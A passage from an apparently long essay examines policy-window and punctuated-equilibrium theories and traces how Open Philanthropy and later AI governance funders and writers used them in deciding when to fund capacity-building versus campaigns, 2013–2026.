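| Policy change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Without friction, policy would move by 2 units every year. With friction, it moves by the same total, 20 units over the decade, but in two jumps. The government does nothing for four years and then, in year 5, changes policy by 10 units, five times that year's new pressure. Positive feedback could make the jump bigger. If a bandwagon adds 50%, policy moves by 15 units when only 10 units of pressure had built up.

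With a lower threshold of 4, policy moves by 4 units every second year. More friction makes changes rarer and larger. Jones and Baumgartner expected to find this relationship across institutions and tested it mainly on budgets.

The model also shows why the size of an event is a poor guide to its consequences. Suppose a scandal adds 3 extra units. In year 1 it brings the total to 5 and nothing happens, but in year 4 the same scandal brings the total to 11 and sets off a large change. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to dropping grains of sand on a pile, where an ordinary grain occasionally starts a landslide. Nobody can measure stored political pressure, so even an observer who fully accepts the model may not know how close a large change is.

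In the model, another burst always comes as long as pressure keeps arriving, but it may take a long time. If the first burst creates institutions that raise the threshold from 10 to 30, the next burst is fifteen years away. Someone making the single-window bet could cite this higher threshold as a form of lock-in.

### What remains when attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs had described bursts of attention in 1972, and he was less impressed by them. Cairney summarises his issue-attention cycle in five stages:

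1. A problem alarms experts, but the public hasn't noticed it.
2. The public discovers the problem and enthusiastically expects a quick solution.
3. People realise that a solution would cost a lot or require them to change their behaviour.
4. Interest declines, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets occasional attention, whether or not anyone has solved it.

On this account, the public rarely stays interested long enough to see a reform through. Downs recognised that a burst of attention could leave new institutions behind, so he and Baumgartner and Jones differ mostly in emphasis. Baumgartner and Jones put those institutions at the centre of their theory. An agency's budget, staff and legal powers do not disappear when press coverage fades. Consistent with their theory, Peters and Hogwood (1985) found that government reorganisations tended to accompany high public attention.

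If people recognize a policy's drawbacks only after Congress has passed a law and an agency has started work, their disappointment comes too late to stop either. Cairney reports that early enthusiasm for nuclear power took about twenty years to give way to recognition of its drawbacks, and by then the policy was hard to reverse. Post-war enthusiasm for pesticides produced arrangements that survived about ten years of opposition.

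In their 1991 proposal, Baumgartner and Jones wrote that positive feedback could work briefly and affect outcomes for decades. Such a burst can help or hurt those hoping to restrain a technology, since the nuclear and pesticide monopolies came out of bursts of enthusiasm, often with no serious opposition present. A group absent from a burst may spend many years dealing with the institutions its opponents designed.

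But Jones and Baumgartner write that later access to the agenda can destroy the institutions that an earlier burst created. In their example, nuclear power, the first burst created the Atomic Energy Commission and the second abolished it. Reactors that utilities had built in the meantime still ran for decades. So the case gives some support to the idea of lock-in, but it counts against the stronger idea that the first institutions determine what follows.

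### Differences from Kingdon

Kingdon studies how a subject or proposal reaches a decision, while Baumgartner and Jones study a whole policy area and the institutions that control it. They describe Kingdon's approach as a "close-up" view and consider it most relevant when a government is thinking about new principles. When a government already has an accepted principle, most new policies are variations on it. Kingdon says less about these periods, which make up most years.

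A window in Kingdon's sense may therefore last a few weeks, whereas a monopoly can last for generations. Beyer and colleagues give the example of Germany's 1913 citizenship law, which changed only incrementally through the Weimar Republic, the Nazi period and decades of the Federal Republic, until parliament passed a fundamentally different law in 1999. Taking that interval as typical would deter a funder from starting work.

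Individuals are also less prominent than in Kingdon's theory. Baumgartner and Jones include policy entrepreneurs, who try to change an issue's image or find it a better venue, but they chart the combined result of many people's efforts. They put less weight than Kingdon on having a worked-out proposal ready, so their theory gives weaker support to the claim that prepared groups gain most, though it does not contradict the claim.

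Punctuated-equilibrium theory and multiple-streams theory both imply that windows matter, but they are not fully independent. Beyer and colleagues admit that work on punctuated equilibrium is still somewhat vague about what causes attention to shift, and that it mostly relies on Kingdon's windows to explain these shifts.

### Entrepreneurs, prediction and a borrowed name

Shockley argues that entrepreneurs are at most incidental to the theory, although Baumgartner and Jones mention them often. He thinks the theory describes how policy changes without explaining why, and quotes their statement that they focused on the consequences of changes rather than the reasons for them. He proposes giving entrepreneurship the same causal role in politics that the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Israel Kirzner gave it in economic change.

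The charge seems a bit strong, since bandwagons, thresholds and shifts of attention are causes, and Shockley concedes that the theory contains them. He objects that they explain why something changed but not why a government chose one policy over another. That is still a large gap for a funder deciding whether to pay for a think tank, who wants to know how much difference a competent group makes during a burst. Punctuated equilibrium offers no estimate of that difference.

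Scholars also disagree about what counts as a punctuation. In 1998 the tobacco companies signed a settlement with the attorneys general of 46 American states. As Shockley recounts, David Givel saw no real punctuation, because state policy from 1990 to 2003 still mainly favoured the industry. Robert Wood thought the settlement was a punctuation. Jeffrey Worsham went back to 1945 and saw a policy monopoly that had been under strain since the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. If the answer depends this much on the period studied and on whether one looks at attention or results, punctuations are as easy to find in hindsight as Kingdon's windows.

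Punctuated-equilibrium theory does not predict when a large budget change will happen. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to trace the exact causes of every change in a government's budget. They say they can predict the overall distribution of changes, with a great many tiny ones, few moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve would allow. This prediction can be tested against data. It is similar to an estimate of how often a region has large earthquakes, which is useful for writing building codes but not for predicting when the next one will happen.

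*Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* proposes tracking changes in a population's cultural outlook to identify which policy images, and therefore which monopolies, are becoming vulnerable. Its test case is the Atomic Energy Commission, whose fate was already known, so the method has not yet been shown to identify vulnerable monopolies in advance. Even if it can, it would not predict when they will collapse.

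The name comes from biology. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most species appear abruptly in the fossil record and then barely change until they die out. The political scientist David Prindle objected that the biological model is mechanical and has no place for agency, whereas politics consists of people making choices. Gould welcomed the borrowing. Baumgartner and Jones's argument is based on attention and institutions, not biology, so the objection mostly concerns the label. "Equilibrium" is also misleading, because the stability of a policy monopoly depends on people who work to maintain it.

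One part of the biological idea worth keeping is Gould's point that a punctuation is short *relative to* the stable period that follows it. An event that looks instantaneous in the rocks may have been very slow by ordinary standards. Baumgartner and Jones similarly warned, in their second edition, against equating a punctuation with a single event, since an event can start a long process. The nuclear monopoly took roughly ten years to collapse, from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. That is brief in an 80-year history, but an organisation founded in 1970, after the collapse had begun, would have had time to hire lawyers, lose some cases and win others.

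## What Open Philanthropy's founders took from political scientists, 2013–2014

Holden Karnofsky, a future funder of AI governance, came to Baumgartner's work through a journalist. On 10 April 2013, while trying to learn how philanthropists influence policy, he interviewed Dylan Matthews, a *Washington Post* reporter. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Dylan Matthews on 04/10/13* (2013), Matthews recommends Baumgartner's book on lobbying in Washington. He also mentions a paper by Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at George Soros's Open Society Institute. The paper compared how well prepared the advocates of health reform and financial reform were when their opportunities came.

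Karnofsky and several colleagues read Baumgartner's book, and by mid-June Karnofsky had spoken to all three men, spending about seven hours with Teles. GiveWell published its own summaries of the conversations, so a memorable phrase in them may be GiveWell's paraphrase.

### The conversation with Baumgartner

Karnofsky spoke to Baumgartner on 3 May. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Frank Baumgartner on 05/03/13* (2013), Baumgartner summarizes his theory that once a settled arrangement of political power starts to break down, the changes reinforce each other and lead to rare but dramatic policy reversals. His examples are the tobacco and nuclear industries, which both once seemed too powerful to beat.

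He also discussed the death penalty, on which he had co-written a book. No American state voted to abolish it between 1972 and about 2007, when New Jersey did. By the time of the conversation, six states had abolished it in six years, five of them by legislative vote. Most people still supported the death penalty in the abstract, but the debate had moved from morality to practical matters such as its cost and the risk of executing innocent people, which is a change of policy image. Baumgartner thought a group of philanthropists had had a huge impact on the abolition movement.

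A funder would like to know when a policy is close to such a reversal. Baumgartner said it would be interesting to develop a model for this, which suggests that he knew of none. He added that an approaching change is usually very salient, though occasionally one happens unexpectedly. An attentive observer might therefore often notice that a policy was becoming vulnerable without being able to say when it would change.

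He also knew of no systematic study of how often philanthropists succeed in changing policy. He thought scholars couldn't count the failures because they had no list of what foundations had been trying to achieve. The closest study he could offer was Mark Smith's, which took the US Chamber of Commerce's ten main legislative priorities for each year from the Second World War to 2005 and found that the Chamber got its way about half the time. That figure is a poor guide to foundations' success, because the Chamber represents the consensus of American business and its priorities tended to provoke organised opposition.

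Baumgartner warned about drawing general lessons from famous successes. Because the civil rights movement won prominent court cases, people believe courts are a good way to help marginalised groups, but he considered the example unrepresentative. The same caution applies to the foundation success stories that people later recommended to Karnofsky.

Baumgartner suggested that a philanthropist could raise public awareness through conferences, influential papers, reviews of research and television programmes. Teles and Schmitt advised spending a decade building up organisations, but Baumgartner doesn't recommend this in GiveWell's summary.

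### Spread betting

Teles and Schmitt wrote *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) for foundations that wanted to evaluate advocacy the way they evaluated clinics and job training. Unlike a food bank, which can show some progress every day, an advocacy group may have nothing to show for years. Issues can stay off the agenda for a long time and then return without warning, so a funder who stops paying for quiet work may miss the opportunity. Their example was the slow persuasion and litigation that led to the 2010 repeal of "don't ask, don't tell," the policy on gay people in the American military.

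Interim targets are an unreliable measure of an advocacy campaign's progress. A small reform can satisfy politicians that they have dealt with an issue while exhausting the people who campaigned for it, and an early victory can alert the opposition. Teles and Schmitt therefore advised funders to judge an organisation by its "strategic capacity", meaning its ability to notice political changes, understand its opponents and adapt.

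They recommended spread betting, which means supporting a wide range of organisations, strategies, scenarios and even issues, because nobody can know in advance which will suit the circumstances. Most of the effort will look wasted, so they advised funders to judge the return on the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. That period should include the years after a law passes, because some reforms last, as airline deregulation did, and others unravel, as the Tax Reform Act of 1986 did.

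Suppose a foundation makes twenty grants of $1 million, each with a 10% chance of producing benefits worth $20 million. The expected benefit is $40 million, twice the cost. If the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, although an evaluator judging each grant separately would expect to call eighteen of them failures. If all twenty instead depend on Congress passing the same bill, which has a 10% chance of passing, the expected benefit is still $40 million, but there is a 90% chance of getting nothing.

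A funder who cares only about expected benefit would be indifferent between these two portfolios, so the example alone is no argument against concentrating on one window. Teles and Schmitt's argument depends on the fact that, in practice, nobody knows that the bill has a 10% chance. If the true figure is 1%, a funder who has staked everything on the bill will almost certainly lose everything.

This approach makes failure hard to recognise, because a funder can excuse almost any result if years without action may still have been a good use of money. Teles and Schmitt relied on evaluators with good political judgement to prevent this. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, which discusses their essay, offers funders a more structured method with nine conditions to check, including favourable timing.

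### Health reform and cap and trade

The essay compares two American campaigns that culminated around 2010, one of them for health reform. After reform failed in the early 1990s, advocates spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and media work. Think tanks and advocacy groups worked out the main policies well in advance and gave presidential candidates a workable plan. For years, foundations had funded discussions that included small businesses, which could have blocked a bill. By 2007 funders had also set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots campaigns aimed at key legislators. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

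The other campaign was for cap and trade, a scheme that limits total greenhouse gas emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. Its advocates worked for more than a decade. Their bill never reached the Senate floor, even though they had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, many well-funded environmental groups behind a single proposal, and substantial support from large companies.

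Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly "dumb luck", though one campaign may also have been run with more skill or enthusiasm. They thought that most campaigns turn out like the one for cap and trade, however well designed and funded.

This counts somewhat against the claim that prepared groups gain most. Preparation may be close to necessary for a reform as complicated as the Affordable Care Act, but it clearly wasn't sufficient, and two cases can't show how much it improved the odds. It could still be worth funding. Raising a campaign's chance of success from 2% to 10%, for example, would be very valuable even though nine out of ten prepared campaigns would still fail.

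By the time he spoke to Karnofsky, Teles had a more specific explanation. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Steve Teles on June 12, 2013* (2013), he argues that climate groups had put everything into cap and trade and couldn't switch when it got a bad name. But he also says that funders had tried to unite health campaigners behind one policy, and they won, so relying on one policy can't be the whole explanation. Schmitt told Karnofsky that there was no consensus about what had gone wrong.

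Congress did pass a large climate law in 2022, based mainly on tax credits. Groups that had survived the 2010 defeat and were willing to support a different policy therefore had another chance.

### Capacity or a campaign

GiveWell's notes of the April conversation with Matthews already described the choice Karnofsky faced between funding a campaign on one issue at an opportune time and strengthening organisations so that they would be better prepared when such a time came. Matthews favoured building capacity for issues that need one big bill, such as health care, climate change and immigration. For foreign aid, he thought good relationships with Congress and the administration might matter more, to get small changes passed.

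Teles was the strongest advocate of funding capacity. He said that influencing policy was "not hydraulic", meaning that a given amount of pressure doesn't produce a proportional result. Opponents learn to counter any tactic that works, so he advised Karnofsky to give organisations general support and let them change tactics. He thought a good executive would always move money faster than a funder could. On climate change, he suggested spending 10 to 20 years on groups that didn't yet see the issue as theirs, such as evangelical Christians.

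Schmitt also valued sustained organisation, and credited philanthropists with providing it in the campaign for same-sex marriage. But GiveWell's *Two conversations with Mark Schmitt on May 22 and June 14, 2013* (2013) includes a counterexample, in which a short advocacy campaign apparently did more than a programme with nine times the money. After a 1996 welfare law cut off many benefits to legal immigrants, Soros's foundations spent $45 million helping immigrants become citizens and $5 million on advocacy. The citizenship programme helped some people but ran into a long backlog. Schmitt credited the advocacy with changing the law two years later, though he thought there had been less room for such targeted efforts since the 1990s.

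Teles and Schmitt both misjudged the timing of the policy window for immigration reform. Teles predicted that Congress would pass a bill within a year or two and would then be unwilling to revisit the subject for about a decade. Schmitt thought the effort was already in its "end game". Both reasonably concluded that a new funder should prepare for the work that would follow the bill. The Senate passed a bill later that June, but the House never voted on it, so a funder who followed this advice would have prepared to implement a law that Congress never passed.

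Advocates of same-sex marriage had made the opposite mistake. According to Schmitt, many of them thought the California lawsuit had come too early, but it succeeded faster than they expected.

Matt Stoller, another former fellow of the think tank where Schmitt worked, was less convinced by long time horizons. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Matt Stoller on August 27, 2013* (2013), he distinguished "downhill" areas, where progress had begun or seemed likely soon, from "uphill" ones. He thought philanthropists could strongly influence the details of reform in downhill areas. He complained that Teles and his network used talk of long-term accomplishment to hide short-term failures, and argued that a competent organisation should also have some immediate effect.

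Stoller was mostly complaining about the Democratic Party's think tanks and campaign groups, but his objection applies to anyone who funds policy capacity. A think tank that has achieved nothing can always say that its window hasn't opened yet. Schmitt observed that long-term work usually brings some opportunities along the way, so a funder can partly check this claim by asking whether the organisation used the small ones.

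### Karnofsky's conclusion in November 2013

Karnofsky published what he had learned in a series of posts that autumn. He had come to think that money might influence policy most when its effects were indirect, long-term and complex, as he wrote in *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics* (2013). Those effects are also the hardest to measure. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, he reported that he had found no systematic work on how often philanthropic efforts to influence policy succeed, and that the largest claimed successes were generally the hardest to assess.

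The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began its work against smoking in 1991 and was spending about $20 million a year on it by 1993, but there was little sign of progress until after 1996. It eventually spent about $700 million. If that persuaded 10 million people not to smoke, the cost was about $70 per person. The foundation's own evaluation put the number between 5.3 million and 14.2 million, which would make the cost about $49 to $132 per person. Karnofsky had not checked these figures, and used them only to show that policy work might compete with GiveWell's best charities.

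Karnofsky (2013) set out his main conclusions on 21 November in *How to Approach Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*. He attributed to Teles and Schmitt the view that philanthropists should spend a decade or more building organisations, so that these are ready when the right political moment comes, at a time and in a way nobody can predict. He added that his conversations with them and with Baumgartner had reinforced this view.

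A funder therefore shouldn't worry much about whether a reform looks feasible today. Karnofsky thought the better question was "Can I strengthen the groups that share my general perspective?" He suggested looking for groups with less capacity than the importance of their issue would justify. Strong opposition was no reason to stay away, because groups with far fewer resources than their opponents sometimes win.

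Karnofsky saw much merit in this approach, but he hadn't vetted the case studies behind it. He also thought that planning over very long periods is harder, and that the change a funder eventually gets may not be the one it wanted. In particular, a group that agrees with the funder today may disagree by the time it has any influence. He left open whether the larger potential impact of long-term work made up for this extra uncertainty.

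Karnofsky listed two alternatives. The first was to choose issues on which change already looked imminent and try to help secure it or improve the details. An unnamed adviser, probably Stoller, had suggested drugs, criminal justice and surveillance by the National Security Agency, which nearly matches Stoller's list of downhill areas. The second was to put great weight on political tractability and expect concrete results fairly soon, even if the issues were less important. Karnofsky thought Pew Charitable Trusts might work this way, since it seemed to expect tangible results in about five years.

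Karnofsky said he had heard the capacity-building view expressed most often and most articulately. His advisers were closely connected, though, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Teles and Schmitt had written the essay together, Matthews had recommended work by Teles, Schmitt and Baumgartner, and Teles told Karnofsky to read Baumgartner.

### "Windows of opportunity" in 2014

The following May, Karnofsky explained in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* how GiveWell Labs would choose which American policy issues to work on for the next several years. His criteria were importance, tractability, and crowdedness, meaning how many others were already pushing for similar goals. He was looking for issues that stood out on one of these and did reasonably well on the others. He also wrote that GiveWell had hired Teles as a consultant, and called him the only person GiveWell had found who had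 extensively studied philanthropy's historical role in politics.

In *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, he called issues that stood out for tractability "windows of opportunity". These were issues where something in the political landscape seemed to be shifting in a way that could make policy unusually prone to change for the next several years, possibly longer. He warned against paying much attention to very short-run tractability, such as whether an issue was in the news or before Congress, because GiveWell Labs wanted to build up organisations over several years.

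This kind of window lasts for years, unlike the one that opens after a bridge collapses, and a funder can notice it early enough to hire people. It resembles the weakening of a policy monopoly more than Kingdon's brief opening. Kingdon's name does not appear in the notes of the conversations with Matthews, Baumgartner, Schmitt, Teles or Stoller.

Criminal justice was his best example. Incarceration was historically high, crime was falling, state budgets were tight, and some conservatives had become interested in locking up fewer people if it could be done safely. Karnofsky writes in *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform* that GiveWell first became interested in the issue through its early conversations, particularly the one with Teles. Marijuana policy also seemed to have a window, but he thought the benefits would probably be smaller. Same-sex marriage looked so close to victory that another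 large funder would make little difference.

An open window was therefore only one reason to choose an issue. Karnofsky was also interested in labour mobility and macroeconomic policy, which he called "ambitious longshots" because the stakes were enormous but the prospects for change were doubtful. In his *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), he wrote that the organisation was trying to hire someone for criminal justice, factory farming or macroeconomic policy, and he gave a window of opportunity as the reason only for criminal justice.

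### From these ideas to AI

The advice Karnofsky received supports three of the five claims in the window argument: that policy changes in bursts, that nobody can reliably predict when the bursts will come, and that prepared groups gain most. The support is mainly expert opinion and a few case studies, and the comparison with cap and trade weakens the third claim somewhat. The advice offers less evidence that the bursts are short, because the windows Karnofsky described in 2014 were long enough for an organisation to start late and still be useful.

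His advisers gave little reason to think that only one burst would matter. Teles came closest when he said of prison reform that "there might only be one chance to do this right". He feared that a state would release prisoners, manage them badly and discredit the idea. He proposed starting in a state with a competent administration, so he was more worried about a botched reform than a missed date. His prediction about immigration implied a gap of about ten years between windows, but the window he expected to close first never produced a law.

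In 2013, Karnofsky thought that tractability could change quickly and unpredictably, which counts against betting on a single policy window. His 2014 framework does allow a funder to favour an issue whose window seems to be open, as long as the window is expected to last several years.

It is less clear how much this influenced the later grants for AI governance. The five conversations were mostly about American domestic policy, with some discussion of foreign aid, and nobody in GiveWell's notes mentions AI. In May 2014 Karnofsky treated global catastrophic risks as a separate category. Apart from climate change, he hadn't yet found a clear case where a particular policy change seemed highly important for one of the greatest of these risks. He wanted to gain experience of policy work on other issues, and hoped to be "well-positioned" to work on catastrophic risks if that became important.

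That passage shows a general intention to prepare before knowing what to ask governments for. In AI governance, Open Philanthropy later funded much the same things Teles had recommended, including organisations and people's careers. It is reasonable to infer that the earlier advice influenced Karnofsky, but a funder that had never heard of policy windows might have made many of the same grants because it couldn't tell which AI laws would do good.

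## Window arguments in AI governance funding, 2015–2026

Open Philanthropy's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a brief first look at the subject, shows little urgency. Staff thought it plausible that people would develop systems capable of many or even all human cognitive tasks "some time this century". They did not want to make grants a priority until they had studied what a philanthropist could usefully do. Coefficient Giving still hosts the page, with a note that its thinking has since changed.

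By 2026 some people in the field believed this might be the last good chance to get governments to act. The funder had also become more hurried, but didn't go that far. This change seems to have come mostly from shorter estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, with little influence from political science.

### Karnofsky's case in 2016

Karnofsky (2016) announced on 6 May, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He gave his reasons in a second post that month, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He held that estimate with only moderate confidence and thought the technology could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away.

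If the work has a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years, the stakes have to be ten times as high as on another issue to justify the same effort, other things being equal. Karnofsky thought the stakes were more than high enough to offset the low odds. His biggest reservation had long been that work on such a distant technology could easily be futile.

He nevertheless thought a philanthropist should treat a 20-year period as "urgent". Philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it helps organisations and research fields grow, so a funder that waits until the technology is close has probably waited too long. He noted that he had already written about this approach for policy work, which confirms that he applied the lessons of 2013 to AI. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have worked on the subject,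 but with lower priority.

Karnofsky called these 20 years a "window", but he meant the time before the technology might arrive, in which several policy windows could open and close.

He came closest to saying that only one burst will matter when he compared types of risk. He gave job losses and inequality lower priority partly because they would probably develop gradually, "with opportunities to respond". Misuse and accidents might not allow that, particularly if AI improved quickly and unexpectedly. This argument is about the technology, so someone who fully accepted Kingdon's theory could still reject it.

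In 2016 Karnofsky believed that publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, and he worried that this could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. He also expected many people to be intensely aware of the risks once transformative AI was very close. On that view, a funder doesn't need to create attention and can concentrate on making sure that some people understand the subject well when attention arrives.

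### The grant to CSET in 2019

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a think tank at Georgetown. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, staff expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent if research kept progressing quickly. They thought the effects of that action would depend on details that were hard to foresee, so they wanted policymakers to have good advice over the long run. This approach closely resembles what Teles and Schmitt had recommended. The expectation of more frequent demands also implies that there would be several policy windows.

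Open Philanthropy staff thought that national security officials focused too much on being technologically ahead of rivals, which doesn't prevent accidents or arms races. They took this view partly from a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that the organisation had paid to publicise. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the grant looks like an attempt to influence the policy image of AI while it was still forming.

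On the grant page, staff made a case that sounds like a window argument but was based on the rarity of the team. They called the grant the best chance they could expect for some time to fill an important gap. The team's leader, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence community's research agency, and staff wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left.

Open Philanthropy also feared that the grant was premature. People understood advanced AI so poorly that CSET might have no useful advice to give, and drawing attention to the subject might lead to harmful regulation. Anyone who believed that a single policy window was about to open would have had less reason to worry about drawing attention to AI.

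Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to about $102 million, so in this case the capacity did keep receiving funding.

A funder can also fund CSET without making a policy-window argument. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, a notice of a $275,000 grant to CSET in October 2024, credits CSET with helping policy leaders respond to the rapid expansion of AI.

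### Nunn–Lugar and the missing list of goals

The Nunn–Lugar programme, which Open Philanthropy cited in its 2020 account of its AI governance grants, may not be a strong argument for early preparation. The two foundations paid for the task force after they saw the threat from the Soviet Union's collapse, quickly finding and paying people who knew the subject. The report, the briefing and the bill all came in 1991. Someone had presumably supported those experts for years beforehand, but a foundation that had spent its whole budget on preparation in 1989 could not have paid for the task force.

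There were also opportunities to act before and after 1991. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had failed to reach an arms agreement at Reykjavik in 1986, and the United States later revised the Nunn–Lugar programme several times and extended it to other weapons and countries.

Open Philanthropy's larger difficulty was that it didn't know what to ask governments for. It was unsure whether regulation would do good, and equally unsure about speeding up AI development. Faster growth might make politics more cooperative, but it would leave less time to prepare technical and legal safeguards. Staff had no concrete list of goals because their expectations were still in "a great deal of flux". Field building was a sensible response, since new researchers could help work out which goals were good.

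Kingdon's theory presents a dilemma for funders that are unsure which AI policies to support. If a proposal needs years of softening up, a funder that waits until it is sure may have nothing familiar to offer when a window opens, but one that starts earlier may be promoting a harmful law. The theory doesn't resolve this dilemma because it explains which proposals succeed without addressing whether they should.

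The cluster of grants in 2020 is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy saw a policy window approaching, because staff wrote that annual spending varied greatly with how much time they had and which opportunities they happened to find. Neither the 2020 account nor the CSET grant page mentions Kingdon, multiple streams or punctuated equilibrium.

### Later calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy continued to fund preparation without tying it to a particular political moment. In a call for capacity-building projects, it wrote that "transformative" progress was possible in "the coming decades". It offered to pay for courses, fellowships, events and media to bring more people into work on AI risk or support those already doing it. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* records a grant of $441,613 for research and a talent pipeline, and also gives no argument about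 timing.

The separate call for AI governance proposals was more urgent. In it, Coefficient Giving, still under its old name, warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm "soon (e.g. in the next 15 years)". It asked for government policies detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement, which is close to Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready.

The call departed from Teles's advice to give general support. It set a higher standard for general support than for specific projects, and expected an organisation's future plans to resemble its past successes. That's a reasonable way to avoid wasting money, but it favours groups that repeat their past work, and a policy window may require different work.

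The call referred smaller projects to other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy. Their reasons may differ from Open Philanthropy's. Philanthropists with broader interests in technology have also spoken of urgency. Anamitra Deb, a managing director at Omidyar Network, co-wrote the paper *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*.

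In 2025 Open Philanthropy advertised for someone to lead its engagement and advocacy on US AI policy. This suggests it now wanted to influence particular decisions as well as build the field.

Coefficient Giving also saw a limit to what its own money could buy. It explains that a policy group's funding affects who will listen to it, so conservative groups benefit from conservative funders and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. Nobody knows which party will hold power when a policy window opens, so if one donor funds every group, a change of government could make much of the field's capacity less useful at once.

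Even the "urgent" expansion that Coefficient Giving announced in September 2026 stopped short of a single-window bet.

### Perry and Uuk bring in Kingdon

People outside the funding organizations made the explicit link between Kingdon and AI risk. Perry, an independent researcher, and Uuk, a member of Effective Altruism Estonia, complained in 2019 that work on AI policy had mostly asked what governments should do and neglected how they make decisions. They reasoned that some AI risks, such as an arms race, may require state action, and that states will act only when a policy window opens. Because windows open only "every once in a while", Perry and Uuk asked how many chances people trying to reduce AI risk would get.

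They didn't answer the question. Their example was Bill Clinton's failed health reform. The window for health reform reopened under Barack Obama, so the example implies a single chance for AI policy only if transformative AI arrives before another window opens.

Perry and Uuk wrote that an issue needs a sudden "focusing event" before the public or specialists will discuss it, whereas Kingdon thought that indicators and feedback could also draw attention. They treated AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol as such an event, a "Sputnik moment" that drew wide attention, especially in China. Because such an event can also encourage an arms race, as they warned, a group waiting for attention to AI may get the wrong kind.

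They suggested that groups work first on less speculative AI issues, to gain contacts and a reputation, and begin with policies that require little political capital, such as creating an advisory body. However, a weak measure of that kind can close the policy window.

The right preparation also depends on the type of policy. Perry and Uuk expected safety standards to interest mainly regulators, experts and companies, while a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI would divide the whole country. A think tank with good technical staff might influence a dispute over safety standards but have little effect on one over basic income.

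### Small wins or one large demand

People discussing AI policy often confuse policy windows with the Overton window, which is the range of ideas that people take seriously. An idea can stay inside the Overton window for decades without any government being ready to adopt it.

In *tlevin's shortform* (2024), tlevin, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy writing in a personal capacity, questioned how people in AI safety used the Overton window. Some advocates hoped that radical proposals would make moderate ones look reasonable. tlevin thought such proposals could instead make the whole field look unreasonable to busy officials, and that effective groups in Washington more often won small changes and built on them. tlevin knew of no systematic evidence either way and asked for some.

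Other people with experience of policymakers disagreed. One replied that Congress now passes fewer and larger bills, which favours large demands. But some of those bills are collections of small proposals attached to legislation that has to pass, so the trend partly supports tlevin's position. Another had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. None had complained about radical ideas, but they disliked visitors who didn't understand procedure. That is useful evidence, though officials who found the ideas absurd may never have agreed to a meeting.

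For tlevin, the better strategy depended on how much time remained before transformative AI. If it was about three years away and there was no time to build on small wins, tlevin thought it would be better to "take a 2% shot" at a policy that would actually work. If it was five years away, tlevin preferred to win something in 2024, something more in 2026, and the main goal by 2029.

Suppose a group has a 2% chance of winning its main policy directly. If it first wins two modest laws, each with a 50% chance, its chance of then winning the main policy is 20%. The gradual route succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5% of the time, so it is the better choice. But if transformative AI will arrive after the first law, the gradual route can't reach the main policy in time, and the direct attempt is better even though Congress is just as willing to act as before.

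tlevin's example of progress that would be hard to reverse was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its reporting requirements gave a government office the authority to collect information on advanced models, and a later government could expand that office without having to create it. A later government revoked the order instead. Small wins may last longer when Congress writes them into law, but they are also harder to get.

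In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) thinks the concern for respectability is largely a mistake. He devised a campaign in which the advocacy group ControlAI talks to politicians directly about extinction risk. He thinks most politicians have never heard the argument, and that the main task is therefore to tell them.

### Preparing for a crisis

Several writers expect the next policy window to follow a disaster. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, written after the 2025 AI summit in Paris, recommends building plans and capacity for a sudden change in what people take seriously. It rates an AI disaster as the most likely cause and mass unemployment as the next most likely, and expresses doubt that gradual coalition building will be enough.

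Sherman, who publishes as gabsherm, explicitly relies on Kingdon in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026). She thinks the field already has good proposals but lacks "positioning", which mostly means being known and trusted before a crisis. She recommends that advocates get to know the congressional staff who draft laws, circulate proposals short enough to start a negotiation, and explain the problem in advance so that industry doesn't get to define it. She reports that more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI, so industry has already done much of this.

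Sherman presents this as a hypothesis to test. The crisis laws she discusses all came from proposals and relationships inside government, as she acknowledges, so they don't yet show that an outside group can do the same.

She then adds a claim that Kingdon doesn't make. On most issues, campaigners who lose can regroup and try again after an election, because the danger stays about the same. AI may change so fast that advocates get only a "handful" of windows over the next few years, and a bad response to one would leave them worse off for every later decision. The claim that windows will be few depends on AI timelines, while the claim that a bad response would do lasting harm is a mild form of lock-in, for which Baumgartner and Jones's work on institutions gives some support. Even so, she expects more than one window, so her argument doesn't justify betting everything on a single one.

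### "Now or potentially never"

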